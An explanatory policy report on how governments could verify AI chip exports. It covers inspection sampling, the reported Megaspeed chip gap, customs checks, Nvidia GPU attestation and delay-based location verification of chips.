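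Finally, the operator must not be able to pass off something else as a missing server. If the inspector recognises only a share *d* of the substitutes, *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *d*. With 37% of the servers missing and half of the substitutes fooling the inspector, the number of draws rises from 7 to 15. If every missing server is replaced by a replica and the inspector only reads labels, *d* is zero and a sample of any size will fail to reveal that servers are missing.

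An honest operator can fail the test too. If 1% of its servers are away for repair, a sample of 29 has a 25% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. If one server is absent, inspectors should ask for its repair record. Several absences with no records to explain them justify a full count.

### The missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, whose clients include the Chinese technology group Alibaba, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia less than three years after its founding in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, summarised in Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, according to Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI. The difference of about 50,000 is 37%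 of the imports.

Stanciuc instead describes the gap as a shortfall in the number of chips that Nvidia told US officials its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. If that is right, at least part of the disagreement is between two sets of records, and a chip missing from Nvidia's sales figures can still be in the data centre.

Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing. Megaspeed denied any diversion, said it complied with US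 export controls and referred further questions to Nvidia.

Storage is a plausible explanation. The same article reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. A company expecting to need permits soon would have had good reason to buy chips before it had room for them. Megaspeed was also seeking more room, and the records that Reuters reviewed include a May 2025 agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts in 2026. Housed in eight-chip servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips would need about 63 megawatts before cooling, and somewhat more if they were newer models.

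Part of the gap could have other innocent explanations. The 17,544 GB300 chips arrived in November 2025, so if Nvidia finished its catalogue before then, they account for about a third of the gap. Chips that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import figures. The company's records show transfers within the group, such as a $44 million agreement for 200 servers with H200 chips.

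Some of the evidence fits these explanations poorly. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. According to Huang, Nvidia stopped selling because of the refusal to open the boxes. That refusal is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's later assurance that everything was in place, unless its staff eventually saw inside. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and says that since then the Commerce Department has allowed it to send only parts and replacement components. The GB300 chips arrived five months after the ban. Records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered GB300 modules from Aivres, a Californian supplier, so a list of Nvidia's direct sales would have been incomplete.

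The reported figures are also inconsistent with each other. More than half of the imported chips, or over 68,000, belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of those in the data centres. If the rest of the 86,000 catalogued chips were older models, Nvidia found roughly 80,000 older chips, while the company's known imports included fewer than 68,000. The catalogue may have included Blackwell chips stored elsewhere, or the customs data may have missed some older chips. In the second case, more than 60,000 Blackwell chips could be unaccounted for, and comparing only the totals would understate the shortage because the extra older chips would offset part of it. Inspectors should therefore compare the counts for each model.

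A gap in a chip count does not prove diversion. Thairath's summary of the 2025 investigation says Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. A matching serial number could provide much stronger evidence. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. If the serial number of one of those chips matched that of a chip Megaspeed imported into Malaysia, investigators would know that the chip had moved and could try to find out who moved it. Without a match, the chips in Shanghai could have come from any of China's many resellers.

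The US government had doubts about Megaspeed before the press did. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. During the joint check in June, the agents interviewed Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither department says how much hardware the agents saw, so outsiders cannot tell whether the visit narrowed the gap. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not state that any had occurred. A licensing authority can act on a risk, but a criminal court needs proof of particular acts, so the December indictment concerns particular orders.

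Malaysia is investigating whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, and Singapore has charged a Chinese national over suspicious purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300. Even if all of these were part of Megaspeed's gap, which the charge does not establish, nearly 43,000 chips would remain unexplained.

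Megaspeed has meanwhile hired a US law firm to count its Nvidia chips and show that it obeyed US export controls, the Thai news site PostToday reported in November 2026. The audit could be useful if the firm starts from the customs records, brings engineers to test the servers and gives the serial numbers to the authorities. A count that starts from Megaspeed's own inventory would only show that the company still has the chips it says it has. In either case, Megaspeed is paying for the audit, and the count comes a year after the press first reported the gap.

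Nvidia's inspections have a similar weakness, because the company was checking on a large customer. Its board opened an independent investigation after Jensen Huang admitted a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia's inspectors may have counted correctly, but a government would want someone else to repeat the count.

### Surprise visits and video calls

An announced visit tests whether the operator can produce the hardware on a given day. With a week's notice, an operator with two data centres can show some servers at the first, load them on a lorry and show them again at the second. The inspector can prevent this by recording serial numbers at both sites, or by sending teams to both on the same day.

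Surprise visits leave no time for such arrangements and make it harder to plan a diversion. If an inspector comes every January, a smuggler can ship the chips in February and have eleven months to find substitutes. If visits come at random times, once a year on average, the chance of one within six months of a diversion is 39%, and within two years it is 86%. But a surprise visit requires a legal power of entry, and even an honest operator may have nobody on duty who can open a customer's locked racks. A reasonable compromise is to announce the day, choose the sample of servers on arrival and give the operator an hour to show each one.

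Buyers can avoid inspections if the rules for choosing whom to visit are predictable. One smuggler's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes. Buyers who know the threshold can split their orders to stay below it. An agency can make this less attractive by also visiting a random selection of small buyers.

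In a video inspection, an employee of the operator carries the camera and the inspector gives directions. The agency avoids travel and can check many more sites, but the inspector sees only what the camera shows, cannot open a case, and may not know which building the camera is in. The inspector can partly make up for these limits with unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to walk from the street to the rack without interrupting the video, hold a freshly written code next to the serial number, or unplug a network cable while the inspector checks whether that server goes offline.

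A power-on test is less convincing over video than in person. The inspector can send a calculation that only powerful chips could finish in time, but the employee on camera could be standing beside a replica while real chips in another country do the work. A correct answer therefore proves only that the operator has access to such chips somewhere. An inspector in the room can rule out remote chips by disconnecting the server from the network and running the calculation again.

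Video is therefore best for routine checks on operators that the agency has already visited, and for quick questions about a single server. The agency needs to send someone in person for a first inspection, or for one that follows a suspicious discrepancy.

### Opening crates at the border

Customs officers have some advantages over inspectors in a data centre. They already have the power to open a shipment, and the owner cannot swap the contents while customs holds the crate. Malaysian officers only had to look into the crates to disprove the declarations on the 72 servers they seized in June 2026 and the 30 they intercepted in October.

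Opening a crate does not by itself show who was behind the shipment or whether it was going to a forbidden user. To find out, customs can send the serial numbers to the manufacturer and ask who first bought the servers. If the buyer was a data centre in Johor whose operator still reports them as installed, the agency knows where to inspect next and has the serial numbers of servers that the operator should be unable to show inspectors.

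Seizures are a poor measure of total smuggling. If each server had eight chips, the two Malaysian seizures together stopped 816. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 640 a day, so the two seizures equal little more than one day of smuggling at that rate.

What an inspection of a shipment can prove depends heavily on which crates the officers open. Taiwanese indictments describe an attempt to smuggle 64 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to China through Japan (Morales, 2026, *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*). Authorities intercepted 56 of them because of problems with the documents, and eight got through. In all, 74 servers in the case reached China. Checking documents catches smugglers who make mistakes in them, but consistent false papers can pass. Opening crates at random and weighing them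 can catch some of the rest. Weighing helps because an eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, and few items declared as a single "component" are that heavy.

Customs officers can also rarely run a power-on test, because few cargo sheds have both a spare 10-kilowatt supply and an engineer who knows the machine. The officers may have to rely on the labels until the servers reach a laboratory.

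## How can a chip prove its identity?

Recent AI chips can prove their identity through attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key locked inside it to sign a reply to anyone who requests proof. The signed reply identifies the chip and lists the firmware it runs. The key is much harder to copy than a serial number, which a smuggler can put on a new label. A verifier who relies on attestation doesn't have to trust the label, but does have to trust the company that issued the key, which for most AI chips is Nvidia.

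### From the key to the signed reply

Attestation uses two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a number computed from a message using a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can create it. A hash is a short code computed from a file of any length. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash.

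The maker fixes a different private key in each chip at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key in its Blackwell chips is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.

A verifier cannot keep a list of every genuine chip's public key, so it follows a chain of certificates back to the maker. Nvidia publishes few details of its chain. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's chain from patents, presentations, source code and experiments, and describes five certificates. The chip supplies one for the key that signs its reports and one for its permanent identity. The driver, the software through which the server controls the chip, supplies the other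 three, which cover the unit that issued the identity, the chip model and Nvidia's root, whose certificate is signed with its own key.

The driver runs on the operator's server, so a dishonest operator could supply a false root certificate and a false chain beneath it. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. This copy is in practice the verifier's root of trust, so if it is wrong, a fake chip can pass every later check.

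Certificates are public, and an operator could show a copy of one long after selling the chip. The verifier therefore makes up a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. The chip combines the nonce *n* with a list of measurements *m* and signs both with its private key *k*:

*s* = Sign(*k*; *n*, *m*)

The verifier accepts the reply only if the signature *s* matches the chip's public key, the measurements and the nonce it just sent. Nonces for Nvidia's chips are 32 bytes long, according to documentation for a verification service run by Intel (2026). That allows about 10^77 values, so an operator cannot record the right reply before sending the chip away.

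The measurements are hashes of the chip's firmware and settings. An H100 report has room for 64 of them, and the verifier compares them with reference values from Nvidia. The chip already refuses to load firmware that Nvidia has not signed, but the comparison is still useful. As Gu and colleagues point out, a signature shows that firmware is authentic, but an authentic old version may have a security flaw that Nvidia has since fixed.

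### Nvidia's attestation services

Nvidia's open-source attestation software kit collects the signed report and certificates from the chip. It can check them locally or send them to Nvidia's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service. The service reads the firmware and driver versions from the report and fetches a Reference Integrity Manifest for each, which is a signed file listing the hashes that version should produce. The service also checks with another Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the hashes and returns a signed result.

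The result describes the chip as well as reporting a pass or a fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists fields including the hardware model, a unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, whether the nonce matched and whether debugging functions were off. In a sample result from Intel, each chip has a 48-digit identifier and the model is "GB100". That code refers to silicon that Nvidia uses in more than one product, so an agency may need other evidence to match the chip to the product on an invoice.

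Nvidia offers attestation in two settings. One is confidential computing, a mode that encrypts customers' data on its way to and from the GPU so that the cloud operator cannot read it. The other is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for chip owners.

| Chip generation | Examples | Attestation in confidential computing | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes, for the H100 since July 2023 | No, monitoring only |
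| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes, since January 2025 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

The dates come from Nvidia's *Releases*, a history of the remote service. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the generations with confidential computing, and Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence gives that service's limits. The status of the older A100, which still turns up in smuggling cases, is less clear. One check in the list of fields accepts its generation, Ampere, but the release history mentions only the H100 and Blackwell.

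To attest an H100 in confidential mode, an inspector needs a protected virtual machine, which requires a suitable Intel or AMD processor in the same server. Gu and colleagues explain that a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets, so the operator has to interrupt whatever the chip is doing. Operators could avoid the interruption by leaving confidential mode on, but when Nvidia tested one language model on B300 chips, it found that this reduced output by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the workload.

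### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a chip holding a key certified by Nvidia answered after the verifier chose the nonce, and that the measured firmware matched Nvidia's reference values. This is strong evidence of the chip's identity, but most of the other claims an agency has to check require further evidence.

The reply does not include the chip's location. A chip in Johor and a chip in Shanghai can both answer over the internet, although the response time can limit how far away the chip could be. The reply also does not identify the user, so it is equally valid whether the customer is a Malaysian university or a company under embargo.

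Attestation also cannot show that the chip's design is benign. The measurements cover firmware and settings, so a circuit that someone hid in the design before manufacture would not change them. The chip would still have its genuine key and pass attestation.

Even the evidence about firmware can go out of date. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. If the operator changes the firmware the next day, the agency will find out only by asking for another report.

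A failed check needs interpretation too. Until December 2024, Nvidia's remote service passed chips running pre-release drivers, whose certificates Nvidia had placed "on hold". The service then began to reject these drivers unless the person requesting the check had opted to accept them. An honest operator with the same chip and driver could therefore have passed in November 2024 and failed in January 2025. A slow connection can also interfere with a check, since Intel warns that its own service returns no result if Nvidia's is unavailable.

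An agency should therefore look at which check failed before it accuses anyone. If the driver version is unexpected, the inspector should usually start by asking the operator's engineers about it. A report with an invalid signature, or with a nonce other than the one the inspector sent, is much more suspicious, and the inspector should repeat the test at once with equipment the agency controls.

### The replica servers again

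Attestation would have exposed the non-working replicas that defendants allegedly used in the Supermicro case, if the missing servers contained chips that support attestation. A replica has no key, so it cannot sign the inspector's nonce, even if its label looks genuine.

To use attestation, the inspector would start each chosen server from the agency's storage device, disconnect it from every network and send a fresh nonce to its GPUs. An eight-chip server should return eight valid reports, each with a different identifier. Disconnecting the server prevents a replica from passing the nonce to real chips elsewhere.

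If replicas have replaced 37% of the servers on a list, an inspector who only reads labels will find none of them, but one who asks seven randomly chosen servers for signed reports has about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The identifiers also stop an operator from showing the same chips at two data centres, because each chip keeps its identifier even if the operator relabels its server during the move.

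The signed result contains the chip's own identifier, but invoices and import papers may list only the serial numbers printed on modules or servers. To prove that these are the chips named in a licence, the inspector also needs a table from Nvidia or the server maker linking the two. Without it, the inspector can establish that a server contains eight genuine Nvidia chips, but not that they are the licensed ones, because the operator might have borrowed them for the inspection.

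Attestation would have helped less with the servers that Megaspeed reportedly kept in warehouses, because a chip without power cannot sign anything. Inspectors would have had to move a sample somewhere the servers could run.

### How much depends on Nvidia

Nvidia issues the keys and certificates, publishes the reference values, decides which certificates to revoke and runs the service that checks the result. If Nvidia made a mistake in any of these tasks, or if someone coerced or bribed its staff, an agency could accept a false report. For instance, an intruder who could sign manifests in Nvidia's name could add the hash of altered firmware to the reference values.

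Outsiders can check little of this. Gu and colleagues could modify and study the part of the driver that Nvidia publishes as open source, but not the code inside the GPU. They couldn't determine which of the chip's security processors produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents name one and a company presentation suggests another. Users are unaffected either way, but the uncertainty shows how much an agency has to take on trust.

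Nvidia's documents also seem to conflict on the most important point, the secrecy of the private key. Nvidia's licence terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, allow it to collect information about a customer's GPU, "including device unique identity key pair and device certificates". A key pair normally includes the private key, which, according to Nvidia's technical documents, never leaves the chip. The most likely explanation is loose legal drafting. A large buyer should still ask Nvidia to confirm in writing that it keeps no copies of the private key, because anyone with a copy could impersonate the chip.

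An agency that uses a second company's verifier still depends on Nvidia to check the GPU. Intel checks the evidence from its own processors but forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's answer in a result Intel signs. Intel also offers a local check of the GPU, but this still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data. An agency that receives results from both companies therefore doesn't have two independent assessments of the GPU.

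How much this dependence matters varies with whom the agency suspects. In export control, the main suspect is usually the operator or a reseller, and Nvidia has little to gain by certifying a replica as its own product. In procurement, a ministry may distrust the maker itself or a government that can give the maker orders. Nvidia's signature is then weak evidence, because it comes from one of the parties under suspicion.

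Nvidia's remote service collects the internet address of whoever uses it and the unique identity of each GPU, according to its privacy notice. An agency that sends every report to the service will therefore show Nvidia which chips it is inspecting, and perhaps where. If the service stops responding, because of a fault or a US government order, the agency's online checks stop too.

### What an agency could run itself

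The verifier is the easiest part for an agency to take over. The agency can read the open-source kit's code, compile it and run the comparison on its own computer. It should obtain Nvidia's root certificate through a separate channel, and can compare its copy with those held by other countries' agencies. According to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local program still fetches manifests and revocation data from Nvidia's cloud in normal use, so the agency relies on Nvidia for the reference values.

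It can store those values in advance. The IETF, which develops internet standards, documents how to download a manifest for an Nvidia network card with an ordinary web request. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software that keeps local copies of manifests and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

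An offline check can miss a certificate that Nvidia revoked after the stored list was saved. Nvidia's terms require companies that store its data for their own customers to warn them that Nvidia may update the data more often than the companies update their copies. To catch recent revocations, an inspector can split the work. In the data centre, the inspector sends the nonces, saves the signed reports and checks the signatures and hashes against stored manifests. Back at the office, the inspector checks online for revoked certificates. Any change to the saved reports in the meantime would invalidate their signatures.

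The agency can also make its own reference values. It could buy a few chips from different sellers, install the same firmware on all of them and record which measurements agree. If a later delivery gives different values, the agency knows that something has changed, whatever Nvidia's manifest contains. But the chips would still match if they all had the same unwanted function from the start.

A more ambitious option is a national register of chips, which could record each chip's identifier and certificate, the server it arrived in, the importer, the declared site and the date of its last valid reply. Importers would register chips when they first switch them on, and owners would report sales, repairs and exports. Nvidia (2025) already provides a public web service for the certificates used in attestation. An agency could use it to help check entries, but not to find out which chips are in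 the country. Malaysia's trade minister complained in December 2026 that the government does not know who imports AI chips. A duty to register them would by itself provide much of that information.

Such a register would be small by government standards. Intel's service accepts reports from up to eight GPUs per request, so 17,000 requests could cover the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported. The agency could send new nonces every few months and follow up on any chips that did not respond. It would also notice if two operators claimed the same chip. If police found a chip abroad and could switch it on, they could use its identifier to trace the importer, even if someone had removed every label.

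Many of the alarms would have innocent causes. A technician who replaces a faulty module changes the identifiers in a server, and a chip may be switched off when the agency's request arrives. The register would therefore need repair records and a grace period. It would also list the country's most valuable computers and their locations, so the agency would have to protect it well. A chip that had left the country could still answer over the internet, so regular replies alone would not show that it was still at its registered site.

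The agency should settle the legal terms before it starts. Nvidia requires a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential-computing software, including the attestation services, but allows free use for product development. A government inspection fits neither description well. One term helps public buyers that rent chips, because a cloud company using the software may not stop its customers from getting it directly from Nvidia. A ministry can therefore ask for an attestation without relying on the cloud company's word.

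### Physical attacks and broken signatures

Nvidia designed attestation mainly to protect a cloud customer from other people with access to the server. Export control is harder, because the suspect may own the chip, keep it in a private building for years and have a lot of money at stake. Researchers have shown physical attacks on protected processors. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's security model excludes the most advanced of these attacks as highly impractical. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips used to enforce policy need protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

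If an attacker did extract a chip's key, an ordinary computer could use it to pass identity checks as that chip while the chip was somewhere else. Every chip has a different key, so the attacker would have to repeat the work for each one, which makes the attack less attractive for hiding 50,000 chips than for hiding a few. In an inspection, the power-on test from the previous section offers some protection, because an ordinary computer with a stolen key still cannot do the calculations of eight GPUs.

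A weakness in the signature algorithm would be much worse, because it could affect every chip at once. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

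The public therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures in AI chips. If they did, an attacker might be able to forge a valid reply without having any chip, or sign a false manifest. Nvidia could replace the algorithms in its cloud services fairly quickly, but the keys in chips it has already sold are permanent. Those chips would need firmware to create a new key with a safer algorithm, if the hardware allows it. Waiting for their certificates to expire would not help either, since the expiry date in Intel's sample is 31 December 9999.

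While a chip's old signatures are still reliable, it can use its old key to sign a new post-quantum key, and an agency can update its register remotely. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, the agency can no longer tell a real chip's new key from a forger's, and inspectors would have to visit the chips and register them again by hand. Buyers can reduce this risk now by asking sellers which signature algorithms the chip, its firmware and its manifests use, and by requiring a move to the post-quantum standards in the contract.

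## Can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A signed reply proves which chip sent it, but not where the chip is. Timing the reply can narrow down the location. The computer that times it, called a landmark server, needs an accurate clock and a location the agency is sure of. With one landmark in Kuala Lumpur, an agency can rule out that a chip sold to Malaysia is running in China, without sending anyone to the data centre. The method usually cannot tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it works only while the chip is switched on and connected.

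### From time to distance

The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the landmark stops the clock when the signed reply arrives. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so if the round trip takes a time *t*, the distance *d* to the chip is at most

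*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. This gives a strict limit of 150 km per millisecond. Light travels about a third more slowly in the glass of an optical fibre, so over an ordinary internet connection the limit is about 100 km per millisecond.

If the landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km by fibre. It could be in Singapore, about 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, because a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre and about 17 even at the full speed of light.

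| Round-trip time to Kuala Lumpur | Strict limit | Limit by fibre | Where the chip could still be, by fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Kuala Lumpur and nearby towns |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | Johor, Singapore, northern Sumatra |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km | Ho Chi Minh City, Jakarta |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km | Shenzhen |

An agency looking for diversion to China should use the strict limit, since a smuggler might pay for an unusually fast connection. This has little downside for Malaysia because Sanya, one of the nearest Chinese cities, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A valid reply within 12 milliseconds therefore rules out Sanya, however fast the connection.

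A dishonest operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, because the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it. The operator could use a computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the number and forward it to a chip in Shenzhen, but the number would still have to travel to Shenzhen and the signed reply would have to travel back. Virtual private networks and proxies also add delay. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberately slowing the replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

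The argument fails if someone extracts the chip's key, since a computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by measurable differences in its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. This is promising, but the tests did not involve thousands of chips whose owners were trying to deceive it.

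### Detours, slow signatures and landmarks

A reply can be slow even if the chip hasn't moved, because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 10 milliseconds, a chip next door to the landmark could appear to be up to 1,000 km away by fibre. The agency can correct for signing time by testing the same model of chip in its own laboratory and subtracting the shortest time it finds.

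Routing is harder to correct for. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an outline that draws on interviews with seven professors, warns that internet providers in countries with less developed networks may send domestic traffic through other countries. If a provider in Johor sent its traffic to Kuala Lumpur through Hong Kong, a reply would take about 50 milliseconds, although the two places are only about 300 km apart.

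The outline suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row and keeping the shortest, since congestion can only add time. The landmarks also time messages to each other. Because the distances between them are known, these timings show how far messages in that region usually travel in a given time, which allows a tighter limit than the fibre one. About one in twenty of the observed distances exceeds the proposed limit, and a smuggler with an unusually direct connection could exceed it too. The tighter limit is useful for routine monitoring, but an agency should use the fibre limit before it clears an operator it already suspects.

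Most GPUs cannot run this exchange, so the server's main processor handles it for them. But if the main processor produces the quick replies itself, the landmark has located the processor and not the GPU. The processor should therefore pass on only messages that the GPU has signed.

Each landmark's measurement puts the chip inside a circle, and several landmarks together put it where the circles overlap. Estimates of how many landmarks a worldwide system would need range from 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which takes the figures from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the cost at $25,000 a year per landmark, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmarks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the earlier work that the outline of the same name builds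 on, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A state checking only its own territory needs far fewer landmarks. Ten would cost $250,000 a year at the CSIS rate, about as much as eight smuggled chips at the price in the Supermicro case. The agency could rent space for them in existing data centres, but should choose sites with direct connections to the chip owners' providers.

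### How accurate is it?

The published accuracy figures range from about 30 to 100 km:

| Source of the figure | Accuracy | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz (2022) | Under 100 km | Median error, with 80 landmarks in Europe |
| Foundation for American Innovation | About 60 miles (97 km) | Median |
| Center for AI Safety | About 50 miles (80 km) | Approximate location |
| CSET | About 20 miles (32 km) | Best case |

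The first figure comes from the outline, which also reports that researchers reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. The next two come from the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* and from the Center for AI Safety, both supporters of a tracking law. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the CSET figure, citing a report in Tech Times. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because a best case should be better than a median. They also may not be independent, since 60 miles is nearly 100 km.

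An error of 100 km hardly matters when the question is whether a chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen, but it matters a great deal in South Korea, because Seoul is only about 50 km from the North Korean border. Checking a chip's location is harder still in Johor, because only a narrow strait separates it from Singapore. To rule out Singapore for a chip 20 km from the border, a landmark beside the data centre would need a reply within 0.13 milliseconds under the strict limit, and signing alone probably takes longer than that.

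The European and American results also come from ordinary internet computers in regions with dense networks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team has demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, but a demonstration is little evidence of how often the method would fail across a whole country. The outline calls for tests in the countries where the chips are permitted. An agency could run such a test cheaply by asking a few cooperative operators to connect servers at known addresses for a month, then counting how many servers the landmarks place in the wrong country.

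### Chips that do not answer

The most important gap is before a chip is first switched on. Avellar notes that delay-based checks provide limited information about chips during shipping and warehousing. If a smuggler sends a crate from the airport straight to China, the chips never contact a landmark in Malaysia. Once installed in China, they can work normally behind a firewall that blocks the landmarks' messages. A diverted chip is therefore more likely to send no reply than to reply from China.

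A chip may fail to respond to a location check even if it hasn't been smuggled. CSIS notes that many data centres restrict outside connections or have none, for security reasons, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. The roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's hardware would not have responded whether they were in a Malaysian warehouse or in China.

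An agency can use a chip's silence as evidence only if it has a list of the chips that should answer and a deadline for each. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips, smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, and 3% of the rest are silent in a given week because of repairs or lack of work. The agency then has about 3,970 silent chips, including the 1,000 diverted ones, which make up about a quarter of the total. That is too many false alarms to justify penalties, but the list is much more useful to inspectors than a random sample, in which only 1% of the chips would be diverted. Operators could show many of the silent servers by video, and the agency could visit the operators that show nothing.

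A smuggler could respond by keeping chips online in Malaysia for a few months and then moving them. The replies would stop after the move, so with weekly checks the agency would notice within about a week instead of at the next annual inspection.

### Satellites and hidden trackers

Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing a reply, but satellite signals are weak and often cannot get through a data centre's walls. The operator would have to install an antenna outside, and the receiver would give the antenna's position, not the chip's. An attacker can also imitate the signals. Europe's Galileo satellites now send authenticated signals, which are harder to imitate, and the outline suggests using these at sites near a border. An inspector would still need to check that the cable from the antenna leads to the right server.

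Shipment trackers can locate chips even when the chips are switched off. US authorities put trackers in selected shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Crouse (2025), *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. Some were in the packaging and others inside Dell and Supermicro servers. The authorities were using them to build cases against smugglers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

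A tracker can reveal a warehouse or reseller that does not appear in any document. But its battery runs down, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it in Malaysia while the servers go elsewhere. It also locates only the box or server it is attached to, so it cannot show where a GPU is once someone has removed it. Customs officers would do best to use trackers on a few suspicious shipments, where their law allows it, and use landmarks for routine checks.

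CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compared these and other methods and concluded that ping-based checks, followed up by inspections, were the most robust and feasible approach. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise said in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only ping-based checks and inspections met all four of CSET's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

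This is plausible, because once the landmarks are running, an extra check costs almost nothing. But a simulation can't show how often real smugglers would beat the system. CSET itself says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention, and sees it mainly as a way to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells a partial version of this system, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 to let data-centre operators monitor the condition and inventory of their GPUs. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as optional software that customers install themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations.

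On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The operators who installed the tool while it was optional probably had the least to hide, so the new requirement matters more than the number of GPUs covered.

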